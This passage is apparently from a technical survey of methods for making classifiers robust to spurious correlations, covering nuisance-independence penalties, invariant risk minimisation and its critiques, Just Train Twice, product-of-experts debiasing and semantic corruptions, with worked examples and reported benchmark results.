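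In this example, a representation that is independent of the nuisance given the label can't predict the label better than guessing. When the nuisance is positive, the input contains no information about the label, so the representation has the same distribution for both labels. Independence requires each label's distribution to stay the same when the nuisance is negative, so the representation can't distinguish the labels there either.

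This objection applies when the nuisance affects how clearly the input reveals the label, as dim light did with the animals' shapes. It does not apply if, as Makar and colleagues assume, the input always determines x*. It applies to NuRD's joint penalty but not to the weaker uncorrelating condition.

Even that condition can exclude useful information. Veitch and colleagues consider an input that is 1 when the label and nuisance are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 guarantees that the label is 1 in every setting, but a counterfactually invariant predictor cannot use the input. The input is not an uncorrelating representation either, because when it is 0, knowing the nuisance still helps predict the label.

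### Newer penalties for continuous or multiple nuisances

Conditional independence is hard to measure when the label or nuisance is continuous, because few examples share the same value. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a simpler condition. The method first removes the part of the nuisance that the label explains, changing the nuisance's values as little as possible, and then requires the model's features to be independent of what is left.

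When all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is what a linear regression of the nuisance on the label leaves unexplained, and the new condition is equivalent to the original one. For one feature and one nuisance, the method finds the direction a, of length 1, that maximises

(1 − λ)(a · C)² / var(y) − λ(a · D)²,

where C is the covariance of the standardised inputs with the label and D is their covariance with the standardised remainder. The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, so the method needs neither a critic nor training in batches.

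In a simulation with 20 input features, ordinary regression had about three times as much error on shifted data as on data like the training set. The two errors became almost equal as λ approached 1. When the nuisance was related to the label in similar ways in both datasets, a λ of 0.84 gave the lowest error on the shifted data, lower than complete invariance did.

The paper also compares methods on 2,377 pairs of training and test distributions. Its proposed method had the lowest test error in 42.9% of them, against 37.9% for ordinary regression and 19.2% for anchor regression, which penalises errors that a recorded outside variable can predict. But the penalty strengths were chosen using the test error, which would be unknown in practice. Ordinary regression tended to do best when the two distributions were similar.

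*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) uses conditional distance correlation, which measures whether examples that are far apart in their predictions also tend to be far apart in nuisance values, given the label. It works with any mix of continuous and categorical variables and several nuisances at once. Calculating it directly needs memory proportional to the cube of the batch size, or a billion numbers for 1,000 examples, but a faster version reduces this to the square, or a million. The faster version matched or outperformed existing methods that use recorded nuisances on six datasets.

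Kavak and colleagues also prove that when the label causes the input, the conditional penalty suits several kinds of nuisance. The nuisance may be a confounder, such as age in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, a variable associated with the label through selection, or a mediator, which the label affects and which affects the input. An analyst can leave a mediator out of the penalty if it carries useful information. The proof concerns average effects, so it doesn't rule out the individual reversals in the example of left-facing and right-facing animals. The proof also assumes that the analyst has recorded every confounder. If one is missing, the penalty still removes dependence on the recorded nuisances, but the model can still use the missing one.

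## Using several environments instead of a named nuisance

Most of the methods so far need someone to name and measure the nuisance. An alternative is to collect data from several environments, which are sources with their own distributions, such as different hospitals or years. If the nuisance relates to the label differently in each environment, comparing the environments can show which features are unstable, even if nobody knows what the nuisance is.

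In the earlier example, features a and b each matched the label 90% of the time in training, so we could not tell from the data which was the nuisance. Suppose we also have data from another country, where a still matches the label 90% of the time but b matches it only 80% of the time. Because b's relationship with the label varies, we can conclude that b is the nuisance if we assume that a's match rate would not change in a third country. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually shuffle data from all their sources together, which destroys the information needed for this comparison.

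### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They consider a quantity y and a list of recorded variables, some of which are its direct causes. If S* is the set of direct causes, then

y = constant + weighted sum of the variables in S* + noise.

They assume that the weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, and that the noise is independent of the variables in S*. Everything else may change, as long as nothing intervenes on y itself. The method has three steps:

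1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a regression and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment.
3. Report the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

If the test wrongly rejects a true set with probability at most α, the report contains only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. S* passes the test with at least that probability, and when it does, any variable that appears in every passing subset must belong to S*.

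The method is conservative. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. With more environments it can identify more causes, but it may still miss some. The computation also grows quickly, because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, and 20 variables have more than a million. Images pose a larger problem, because the recorded variables are pixels and no subset of pixels causes the label "cow".

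### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues search over representations instead of subsets of recorded variables. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation r(x) on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise over r and w: sum over environments e of R_e(w(r(x))),

subject to: w minimises R_e(w(r(x))) in every environment e,

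where R_e is the average loss in environment e. For the usual losses, the best classifier depends on the average label for each value of r. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. For a two-way label, this means that

y is independent of e, given r(x).

A representation that records only the background fails this condition if the probability of a cow given grass is 0.9 in one country and 0.8 in another.

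A regression example in the same paper shows how this differs from the earlier approach. Here x1 causes y and y causes x2. The variance of x1 and the variance of the noise in y are both σ², while the noise in x2 always has variance 1. The best regression coefficients in two environments are:

| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

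Only the regression on x1 has a stable coefficient. Given enough data, the test by Peters and colleagues would reject even this regression, because the variance of its errors doubles between the environments. Minimising the loss in the worst environment doesn't find the regression on x1 either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favours x2.

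The constraint in IRM is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, applies a simpler test. It checks whether multiplying all of a model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. Training then minimises

sum over e of [R_e(f) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²],

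where f is the whole model and w is now a single number.

For example, let the label, digit and colour in Coloured-MNIST each be +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The derivative is the average of f² minus the average of f · y. In the two training environments, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. A model that outputs 0.7 times the colour has a derivative of 0.49 − 0.56 = −0.07 in the first environment and 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07 in the second. Its outputs are too small in the first and too large in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a model that outputs 0.5 times the digit has a derivative of zero in both. The colour model has the lower prediction loss, 0.51 against 0.75 when summed over the environments, so the digit model achieves a lower total objective than this colour model only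 if the penalty strength λ exceeds about 24.

On the images themselves, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% on the test data, where the colours were reversed. IRM reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% on the test data. A model trained on grey versions of the images reached 73.0% on the test data, so IRM achieved most of the improvement gained by removing colour, without colour being recorded as a nuisance.

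### How independence from the nuisance leads to invariance

The environments in a nuisance-varying family differ only in p_D(z | y), the relationship between nuisance and label. Within such a family, a representation that is independent of the nuisance given the label also satisfies IRM's condition.

Suppose that r(x) is independent of z given y, which is the goal of both the conditional penalty and NuRD's joint penalty. Then p(r | y, z) is the same for every value of z. In any member D of the family,

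p_D(r | y) = average of p(r | y, z) over z drawn from p_D(z | y) = p(r | y),

because averaging a quantity that doesn't depend on z leaves it unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives

p_D(y | r) = p(y) · p(r | y) / [sum over labels y′ of p(y′) · p(r | y′)].

The right-hand side does not depend on D, so the label is independent of the environment given r. A method that makes the representation independent of a named nuisance can therefore reach IRM's goal with data from only one environment.

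The last step requires the label frequencies, p(y), to be the same in every environment. Suppose a model detects horns in 90% of cows and mistakenly in 10% of penguins. In an environment where half the animals are cows, an animal with detected horns is a cow with probability 0.9. Where only a tenth are cows, the probability is 0.5. IRM would then penalise the use of horns, although the detector works equally well in both environments. A penalty that compares examples with the same label would not penalise it.

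When the input causes the label, p(y | r) can stay fixed across environments while p(r | y) changes. This can happen if readers judge reviews by the same standards everywhere but the mix of reviews changes. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that matching p(r | y) across environments could in principle work as well as IRM on Coloured-MNIST, but would fail if some environments contained a different mix of digits.

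A representation can satisfy IRM's condition without being independent of the nuisance. For example, if an animal's shape determines the label and the background is the nuisance, a representation that contains both satisfies the condition, because the label is certain once the shape is known.

The weaker uncorrelating condition doesn't guarantee invariance. The background alone is an uncorrelating representation, but grass indicates a cow with probability 0.9 in the original animal collection and 0.1 in the reversed one. The best classifier using this representation therefore differs between the two collections, which violates IRM's constraint.

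### Why nuisance values make poor environments

IRM fails when an analyst treats each value of a recorded nuisance as an environment, with all the red digits in one and all the green digits in the other. Puli and colleagues explain that IRM can only compare environments at values of the representation that occur in both. A representation that includes the colour has no values in common between the red and green environments, so the model can learn a separate rule for each.

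The practical penalty fails in the same way. Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time among both red and green images. A model that outputs 0.8 times the colour has a derivative of 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 in both environments, so it incurs no penalty even though it uses only colour. The conditional penalty from the previous section would penalise this model with the same split, because it compares the predictions for red and green images that have the same label.

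Environments from real sources can have this problem too. A network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system supplied the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, so treating those hospitals as environments would be much like putting red digits in one environment and green digits in another. Two hospitals would be more useful if they used the same two scanners on different mixes of patients.

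Researchers can sometimes split one dataset into environments. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the split is based on a variable that the label does not affect, such as one fixed before the label was determined. Splitting on a variable that the label does affect can destroy the stable relationship that the method is meant to find. A random split preserves the guarantee but doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution.

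### Criticisms of invariant risk minimisation

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can behave very differently from the full one. They used the simplified form of Coloured-MNIST with one digit feature and one colour feature. With the original match rates, both versions of IRM learned to use only the digit. They then raised the digit's match rate to 90% and set the colour's to 80% and 75% in the two training environments. The losses were:

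| Model | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Ignoring the input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version had a higher test loss than ordinary training. Its model follows the digit, but its output has size 0.96 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.29 when it doesn't. Multiplying both outputs by the same number doesn't reduce the loss in either training environment, although adjusting them separately would. Adding more environments wouldn't help, because for a fixed model the derivative in the penalty changes linearly with the colour's match rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them.

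In this example, only the model's confidence suffers. All three trained models follow the digit and are 90% accurate in every environment. But Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant under the true distributions may not be invariant in a finite sample.

IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with two kinds of feature. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the averages of the environmental features for each label vary between environments. When the input is a linear function of these features and each environment has unlimited data, a linear IRM model recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than environmental features. If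 the background contributes 50 environmental features, IRM needs at least 51 environments. With fewer, some predictor that uses the background satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original guarantee for IRM also covers only linear models. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty but fails on distant test data. It uses only invariant features on data close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinary model everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, one version of this predictor differs from the best invariant predictor on fewer than four in a million training examples. A test environment counts as distant for this version if its feature averages differ from those in every training environment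 by a little over 1.4 standard deviations per feature. If the correlations in that test environment are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly every example. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Similar results apply to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

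The broadest experimental criticism came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the IRM paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine algorithms on seven datasets with several environments each. Ordinary training, implemented carefully, matched the best published results. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This matters for IRM because λ has a large effect, and the analyst has no data from the test environment to help choose it.

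Some of the failures come from the way researchers enforce the constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared two ways of enforcing it on variants of Coloured-MNIST. In one variant, ordinary training had a test loss of 0.73, and an ideal reference model had 0.24. IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 with one optimisation method, no better than giving each label a probability of one half, and 0.47 with the other. The paper's own penalty reverses IRM's condition by keeping the average output for each label stable, instead of the average label for each output. Its loss was 0.29 with the better optimisation method. In a harder variant, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 with both methods, compared with 0.64 for the new penalty and 0.58 for the reference model.

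### When the environment affects the label directly

IRM assumes that some representation relates to the label in the same way in every environment. If two hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, identical X-rays can receive different labels, and there may be no useful representation that satisfies this assumption. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) addresses this case by modelling the hospital's effect instead of trying to remove it.

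Their main method gives each environment its own offset. For a two-way label, the model is

log-odds of y in environment e = β · r(x) + γ_e,

where γ_e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Training learns the representation, the weights β and the variance σ² together. A new hospital's offset is unknown, so the model averages its predictions over the possible offsets. This doesn't change which label is more likely, but it makes the probabilities more cautious. For example, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 without an offset, but about 0.78 after averaging over offsets with a standard deviation of 2.

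This method is designed to perform well on average in new environments that resemble the training ones, while IRM is designed to perform well in the worst case. Slavutsky and Blei show that the better choice depends on how much useful information a model loses by becoming invariant. An invariant representation can be nearly optimal if the environment has little direct effect on the label, but predictions get worse if the model discards information about the environment that is present in the input and helps predict the label.

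In experiments, the offset model did better than ordinary training, IRM and related methods on simulated data, a version of Coloured-MNIST, tumour detection in new hospitals and four molecular screening tasks. On the molecular tasks, it was 2 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the next best method. However, on two of these tasks its accuracy barely varied between runs, as would happen if it always predicted the more common outcome, so the accuracy figures may overstate how much it learned about the molecules. The method also assumes that each environment shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it can't fully represent a hospital that applies different criteria only to older patients.

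Recorded environments can also help a model separate the factors they share from those specific to each one. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, learn one code for the shared factors and another for the environment-specific ones, and train a classifier to detect any trace of the environment in the shared code. This suits shared factors that are equally common in every environment, but a disease may be more common in some than in others.

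### Learning the environments

If the data come from only one source, an algorithm can try to create the environments itself. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe this as circular, because finding spurious correlations requires suitable environments, and choosing suitable environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Some earlier methods sort existing examples into a fixed number of environments. Matymov et al. instead treat changes to the data, such as rotating an image or altering its colour, as environments and learn how often to apply each one, alternating between updating the model and updating these frequencies. The approach works with IRM, group DRO and other objectives.

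They report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, with competitive average accuracy. They also prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Moving from the learned mix of environments to another mix raises the average loss by at most √(KL/2) plus a term for the limited sample, where KL is the divergence of the new mix from the learned one. The bound is useful only for small changes, since a KL divergence of 0.02 already allows the loss to rise by 0.1.

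The method still requires prior knowledge. The analyst has to choose the possible changes, and if none of them alters the background, the resulting environments can't reveal that the background is a nuisance. Minimising the basic objective also means choosing environments that reduce the loss, which favours easy ones. A penalty for moving away from an initial mix limits this effect, but the analyst has to choose that mix too.

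### Choosing between environments and a named nuisance

Environments are most useful when an analyst suspects a nuisance but can't identify or measure it. They should contain the same kinds of input, but the relationship between nuisance and label should clearly differ between them. For IRM, the probability of the label given the useful features should also be the same across environments. Two environments may be enough for a single nuisance such as colour, but the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a complicated nuisance could require far more than most projects can collect.

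A named nuisance is the better choice when all the data come from one source, or when each source has its own scanner or background. It also suits nuisances with many possible values, such as an image border, which methods like NuRD can use directly. However, the analyst has to choose the right variable, and the model may still depend on any nuisance the analyst did not name.

An analyst who has both a named nuisance and data from several environments can use the nuisance for training and hold out one environment for testing. If the model does much worse in the held-out environment, the analyst may have missed a nuisance. A change in how common the label is, or in how doctors assign it, could also explain the drop.

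## Working without recorded nuisance values

An analyst who has neither recorded nuisance values nor data from several environments can train two models. The first, a biased model, predicts the label from the nuisance or from whatever is likely to contain it. Its output then changes how the final model learns from the full input, so that examples whose labels can be predicted from the nuisance count for less.

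In the animal collection, the errors of a biased model that used only the background would be the 100 cows on snow and penguins on grass, the same pictures that recorded backgrounds would have picked out. But if the biased model also uses the animal's shape, its errors no longer identify these groups, and the correction can teach the final model to ignore shape. Four common methods make different assumptions about what the biased model has learned:

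| Method | How it corrects the final model | Assumption about the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Repeats the examples that the biased model got wrong | Ordinary training, stopped early, relies on the nuisance |
| Product of experts | Multiplies the two models' predictions during training | The features chosen for it contain the nuisance and nothing semantic |
| Debiased focal loss | Shrinks the loss on examples that the biased model predicts well | The same |
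| NuRD's weight model | Weights each example by p(y) divided by the biased model's output | The same, and its probabilities are accurate |

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, get the biased model from ordinary training. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
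3. Train a new model on all the data, with each of those examples repeated λ times.

If the first model used only the background, repeating its 100 errors nine times would balance the animal collection. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these were only 19.1% of the errors. About half of the errors were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Repeating these images also helped. When Liu and colleagues left them out of the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

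On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 86.7% with JTT and 91.4% with group DRO, which uses recorded groups. On average across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

However, JTT still needed some recorded nuisance values, because Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose when to stop training the first model, along with other settings. The stopping point matters because a model trained too briefly makes errors of every kind, while one trained too long can fit the whole training set and make none. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%. A validation set of about 120 images with recorded backgrounds was enough to reach 86.9%, but one of about 60 gave only 76.0%.

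Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing a stopping point by using a fully trained model. Such a model tends to classify the usual pairings by a shared rule and memorise the rare ones, and memorised predictions should change more easily when the image is altered. Blurring the Waterbirds images changed the prediction for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar used these prediction changes to balance the data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using recorded groups. This was a single run on one dataset with one blur setting, so it's unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

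### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) let the analyst choose the biased model's input. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The biased model receives only the hypothesis, so it has to rely on clues such as negation words, which are common in hypotheses that contradict their premise.

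Their first method, product of experts, combines the biased model's probabilities, b, with the final model's probabilities, f:

p(y) = b(y) · f(y) / [sum over labels y′ of b(y′) · f(y′)].

Training adjusts f to minimise the loss of this combined prediction. Afterwards, the analyst discards b and uses f alone. Suppose f still gives each animal a probability of 0.5. For a cow on grass, the combined probability of "cow" is 0.9, so the example pushes f only weakly towards the right answer. For a cow on snow, the combined probability is 0.1, and the push is nine times as strong.

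Suppose an animal's shape makes "cow" four times as likely as "penguin", and grass makes it nine times as likely. If the animals are equally common, and shape and background are independent given the label, the combined odds are 36 to 1. The biased model already supplies the factor of 9, so f does best by supplying the factor of 4, which is the prediction from shape alone (a probability of 0.8 for "cow"). If the biased model also used the shape, it would supply the full 36 and leave f nothing to learn.

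The biased model affects f only because the formula divides by the sum. Without that division, the logarithm of the product would split into a separate loss for each model.

Debiased focal loss instead multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ · log f(y).

In the animal collection, γ = 1 gives the usual pairings a weight of 0.1 and the rare ones 0.9, so the weights in each group total 90. NuRD's weights of 0.556 and 5 have the same ratio. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default, which would give weights of 0.01 and 0.81. The rare pairings would then have 90% of the total weight, and the background would predict the wrong animal.

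A larger γ can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary data. With an older sentence model called InferSent, debiased focal loss raised accuracy from 68.9% to 73.1% on examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but lowered it from 84.2% to 73.5% on the full test set. With BERT, accuracy on the full test set fell by only one point.

Correcting for one nuisance doesn't protect against another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words can suggest the wrong answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" use the same words, but neither follows from the other. With ordinary training, the model scored 61.9% on HANS. Correcting for hypothesis-only clues lowered the score slightly, to 60.4% with product of experts and 60.6% with debiased focal loss. When the biased model instead used word overlap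 and similar features, the two methods scored 66.3% and 69.3%, respectively.

*BLIND* (2022) adapts debiased focal loss to social biases. Its second model learns to detect signs of bias instead of predicting the label, and one version needs no demographic data. But a model can rely less on a nuisance and still encode it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that debiasing methods can even make biases easier to extract from a model's representation. These methods correct predictions but, unlike NuRD's critic, do not directly penalise nuisance information in the representation.

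### Semantic corruptions

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues build the biased model using knowledge of the semantic features instead of the nuisance. They damage the input until those features are gone, then train a model to predict the label from what remains. If this model does better than chance, it must be using a nuisance. Their impossibility theorem shows that any method needs some knowledge beyond inputs and labels, and here knowledge of the semantic features meets that need.

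Let T(x, δ) be the damaged input, where δ is a random choice such as the order of shuffled pieces. T is a semantic corruption if

T(x, δ) is independent of x*, given z, on every member of the nuisance-varying family,

where x* stands for the semantic features. In other words, once we know the background, the damaged picture gives no further information about the animal's shape.

For images, the simplest corruption is patch shuffling, which cuts the picture into small squares and rearranges them at random. This breaks up a bird's outline but keeps the colour and texture of the water. Region masking hides the part of the image where the semantic features should be, such as the centre of a chest X-ray. The image borders used earlier are an example of region masking.

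Two filters use other properties of the image. In an X-ray, the heart is a bright area with little variation inside it. A frequency filter removes gradual changes in brightness across the image, including the heart's broad shape. An intensity filter blacks out the brightest pixels.

Text allows similar changes. Shuffling words can turn "Jon speaks but Bob does not" into "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which has the same words but a different meaning. Premise masking removes the premise, so a model trained on the masked data is the hypothesis-only model described above.

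### Why shuffling can isolate a nuisance

Puli and colleagues give a small example in which shuffling works perfectly. The label y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The nuisance z comes from a normal distribution with mean D · y and variance 1, so changing D changes its link with the label. The input is three copies of z, with the sign of copy number y reversed. If z is 2, the possible inputs are:

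| Label | Input |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (2, −2, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 2, −2) |

The position of the odd number out is the semantic feature, because it determines the label whatever D is. The nuisance is the sum of the three numbers, which is 2 in every row. A random shuffle makes the odd number out equally likely to be in any position, so its position no longer carries information about the label. But the sum is still 2, so a model can recover z exactly. The best prediction from the shuffled numbers is therefore the same as the best prediction from z.

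With D = 1 and z = 2, that prediction gives the three labels probabilities of about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. NuRD's weights are therefore 1.22, 0.74 and 1.22, the same as if z had been recorded. A model trained on the unshuffled numbers would find the odd one out and give the correct label a probability of 1. Every weight would then be one third, and z would remain correlated with the label.

A second example shows the same for masking. The label is whether two coin flips differ, and the input is two copies of a positive nuisance z, with the sign of each set by a different flip. If we hide the first number, the size of the second still reveals z, but its sign alone gives no information about the label, because the label depends on both signs.

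### What an imperfect corruption costs

Real corruptions lose some of the nuisance and keep some of the semantic features. Puli and colleagues bound the resulting error by comparing two distributions. One is p⊥, the nuisance-randomised distribution. The other, p_T, is the distribution produced by weights that use the corrupted input in place of the nuisance. Their bound is

sum over all (y, x) of |p⊥(y, x) − p_T(y, x)| ≤ m · ε.

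Here ε is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between p(y | T) and p(y | z), the probabilities of the correct label given the corrupted input and given the true nuisance. The factor m is the typical size of 1/p(y | T), which is large when the biased model gives some correct labels very low probabilities. Both are averages over balanced data. Any predictor's accuracy differs between the two distributions by at most half the sum, and so by at most mε/2. In the shuffling example, ε is zero and the two distributions are identical.

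Suppose that a corruption of the animal pictures makes grass look like snow, or snow like grass, in a random 10% of cases. The probability of a cow given apparent grass is then 0.82 instead of 0.9. The resulting ε is 0.24 and m is about 4.0, so accuracy could differ by up to 48 percentage points. The background rule actually scores 74% on the reweighted data instead of 50%, a difference of 24 points. The bound is loose here, but misreading a few backgrounds can still leave much of the correlation in place. Analysts usually can't calculate ε, because that requires recorded nuisance values.

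### Results on images and text

Puli and colleagues tested the corruptions with NuRD on Waterbirds and on detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in X-rays, again with 90% pairings that reverse at test. They used only NuRD's weights, without a critic, and averaged ten runs. They also tested JTT on the original Waterbirds data, training its first model on corrupted images. The table includes two general-purpose alterations, random cropping and Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), for comparison:

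| Input to the biased model | Waterbirds, NuRD | Enlarged heart, NuRD | Waterbirds, JTT (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biased model (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Frequency filter | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
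| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% | – |

On Waterbirds, patch shuffling worked almost as well as using recorded backgrounds. On the X-rays, it closed 72% of the gap between ordinary training and training using a recorded hospital label. The corruption itself was important, because NuRD scored below 70% on Waterbirds when its biased model received the original images.

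JTT without corruption reached 86.5% on Waterbirds, so patch shuffling added only 2.5 points. The gain rose to 6 points when Puli and colleagues weakened the link between background and bird so that the background predicted the label only 75% of the time. JTT then scored 78.6% without shuffling and 84.6% with it, while ordinary training scored 76.1%. An ordinary model relies less on a weak nuisance, so more of its errors come from birds that are hard to recognise.

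The gains on HANS were modest. Ordinary training scored 63.6%, averaged over four runs. Shuffling groups of three words raised this to 66.7% with product of experts and 68.4% with debiased focal loss, close to the 66.3% and 69.3% that the same methods reached with the known features. Premise masking reached only 64.5% and 65.2%. Masking the premise also hides how many words the two sentences share, which is the clue that HANS tests.

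### Why random noise also worked

Gaussian noise raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.0% to 82.0%, about three quarters of the gain from using recorded backgrounds, although it does not target a bird's shape. Puli and colleagues attribute this to how much of the image each feature covers. Averaging over many noisy pixels cancels much of the noise. If the background covers nine times as many pixels as the bird, a model can estimate the background's average colour three times as precisely as the bird's. Noise can therefore hide the bird while leaving the background recognisable.

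The Waterbirds result seems to be weak evidence for the more specific theory behind patch shuffling, because any alteration that damages the bird more than the background could help. Patch shuffling's 4.9-point advantage over noise is also less than two standard errors. The difference is clearer on the X-rays, where patch shuffling scored 77.0% and noise scored 69.0%.

Noise is also unreliable as a corruption. With JTT, one noise level gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.0%, about the same as ordinary training, and the other three gave 0%. Patch shuffling gave about 89% at all four patch sizes. An analyst who knows something about the semantic features therefore has good reason to use a corruption that targets them.

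### Choosing the strength of a corruption

To measure how much semantic information patch shuffling destroys, Puli and colleagues trained models on a version of Waterbirds where bird and background were independent. Only semantic features could help with this task, so accuracy measured how much semantic information survived. Accuracy was 86% for whole images, 73% for patches 56 pixels wide, 64% for 28 pixels and 58% for 14 pixels, where 50% is chance. On the usual training data, biased models given 14-pixel patches were still at least 85% accurate, so they were relying mostly on the background.

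That test needs recorded backgrounds for at least a sample of images. Without them, the analyst can try several strengths and compare the final models on validation data. Puli and colleagues used balanced validation data for NuRD, worst-group accuracy for JTT and 1,000 HANS training examples for the text methods. So JTT and the text methods still used some information about the nuisance, though the training data recorded none.

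An analyst who uses weights to balance the validation data should apply the same weights to every candidate. If each corruption supplied its own weights, a corruption that destroyed everything would leave the data unbalanced, and a model that relied on the nuisance would score well.

A corruption that is too strong destroys the nuisance along with the semantic features. The biased model then does no better than chance, its weights are all about equal, and the final model resembles one from ordinary training. A corruption that is too weak leaves semantic features for the biased model to use, so the final model learns to rely less on those features, which can be worse than no correction. On the X-rays, the lightest intensity filter gave 57.1%, below the 65.3% from ordinary training, probably because much of the heart was still visible.

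High accuracy in the biased model is harder to interpret, because it could come from a strong nuisance or from surviving semantic features. The analyst also has to consider where semantic and nuisance features appear in the image. Patch shuffling can leave a small semantic feature such as a beak intact, and it would scramble a nuisance such as a dog that often stands beside the cows. In one test, the colour of each background patch depended on both the digit in the centre and the patch's position, so shuffling would have destroyed the nuisance. Masking the digit worked, giving 71.1% accuracy compared with 51.7% for ordinary training.

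Validation becomes less reliable when the validation data contain very few examples of the rare combinations. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods on small image datasets with strong correlations and found that this shortage made it hard to choose settings. They also tried to find the groups automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters maps of the image regions that affect a model's predictions, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

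### Finding nuisances in text classifiers

Text makes automated discovery easier, because short pieces of code can describe many possible nuisances. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose such nuisances and check whether a classifier relies on them:

1. A language model receives training examples without their labels and writes simple tests in code, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
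2. Statistical checks keep the features that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. A screening step keeps the features that make the classifier predict the associated label more often even when that label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove each feature while preserving the correct answer. The code confirms that the feature has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
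5. The method counts a feature as exploited if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The edits provide evidence of whether the classifier relies on a feature, which a correlation in the data cannot do. Of ten features found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a newer model, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten.

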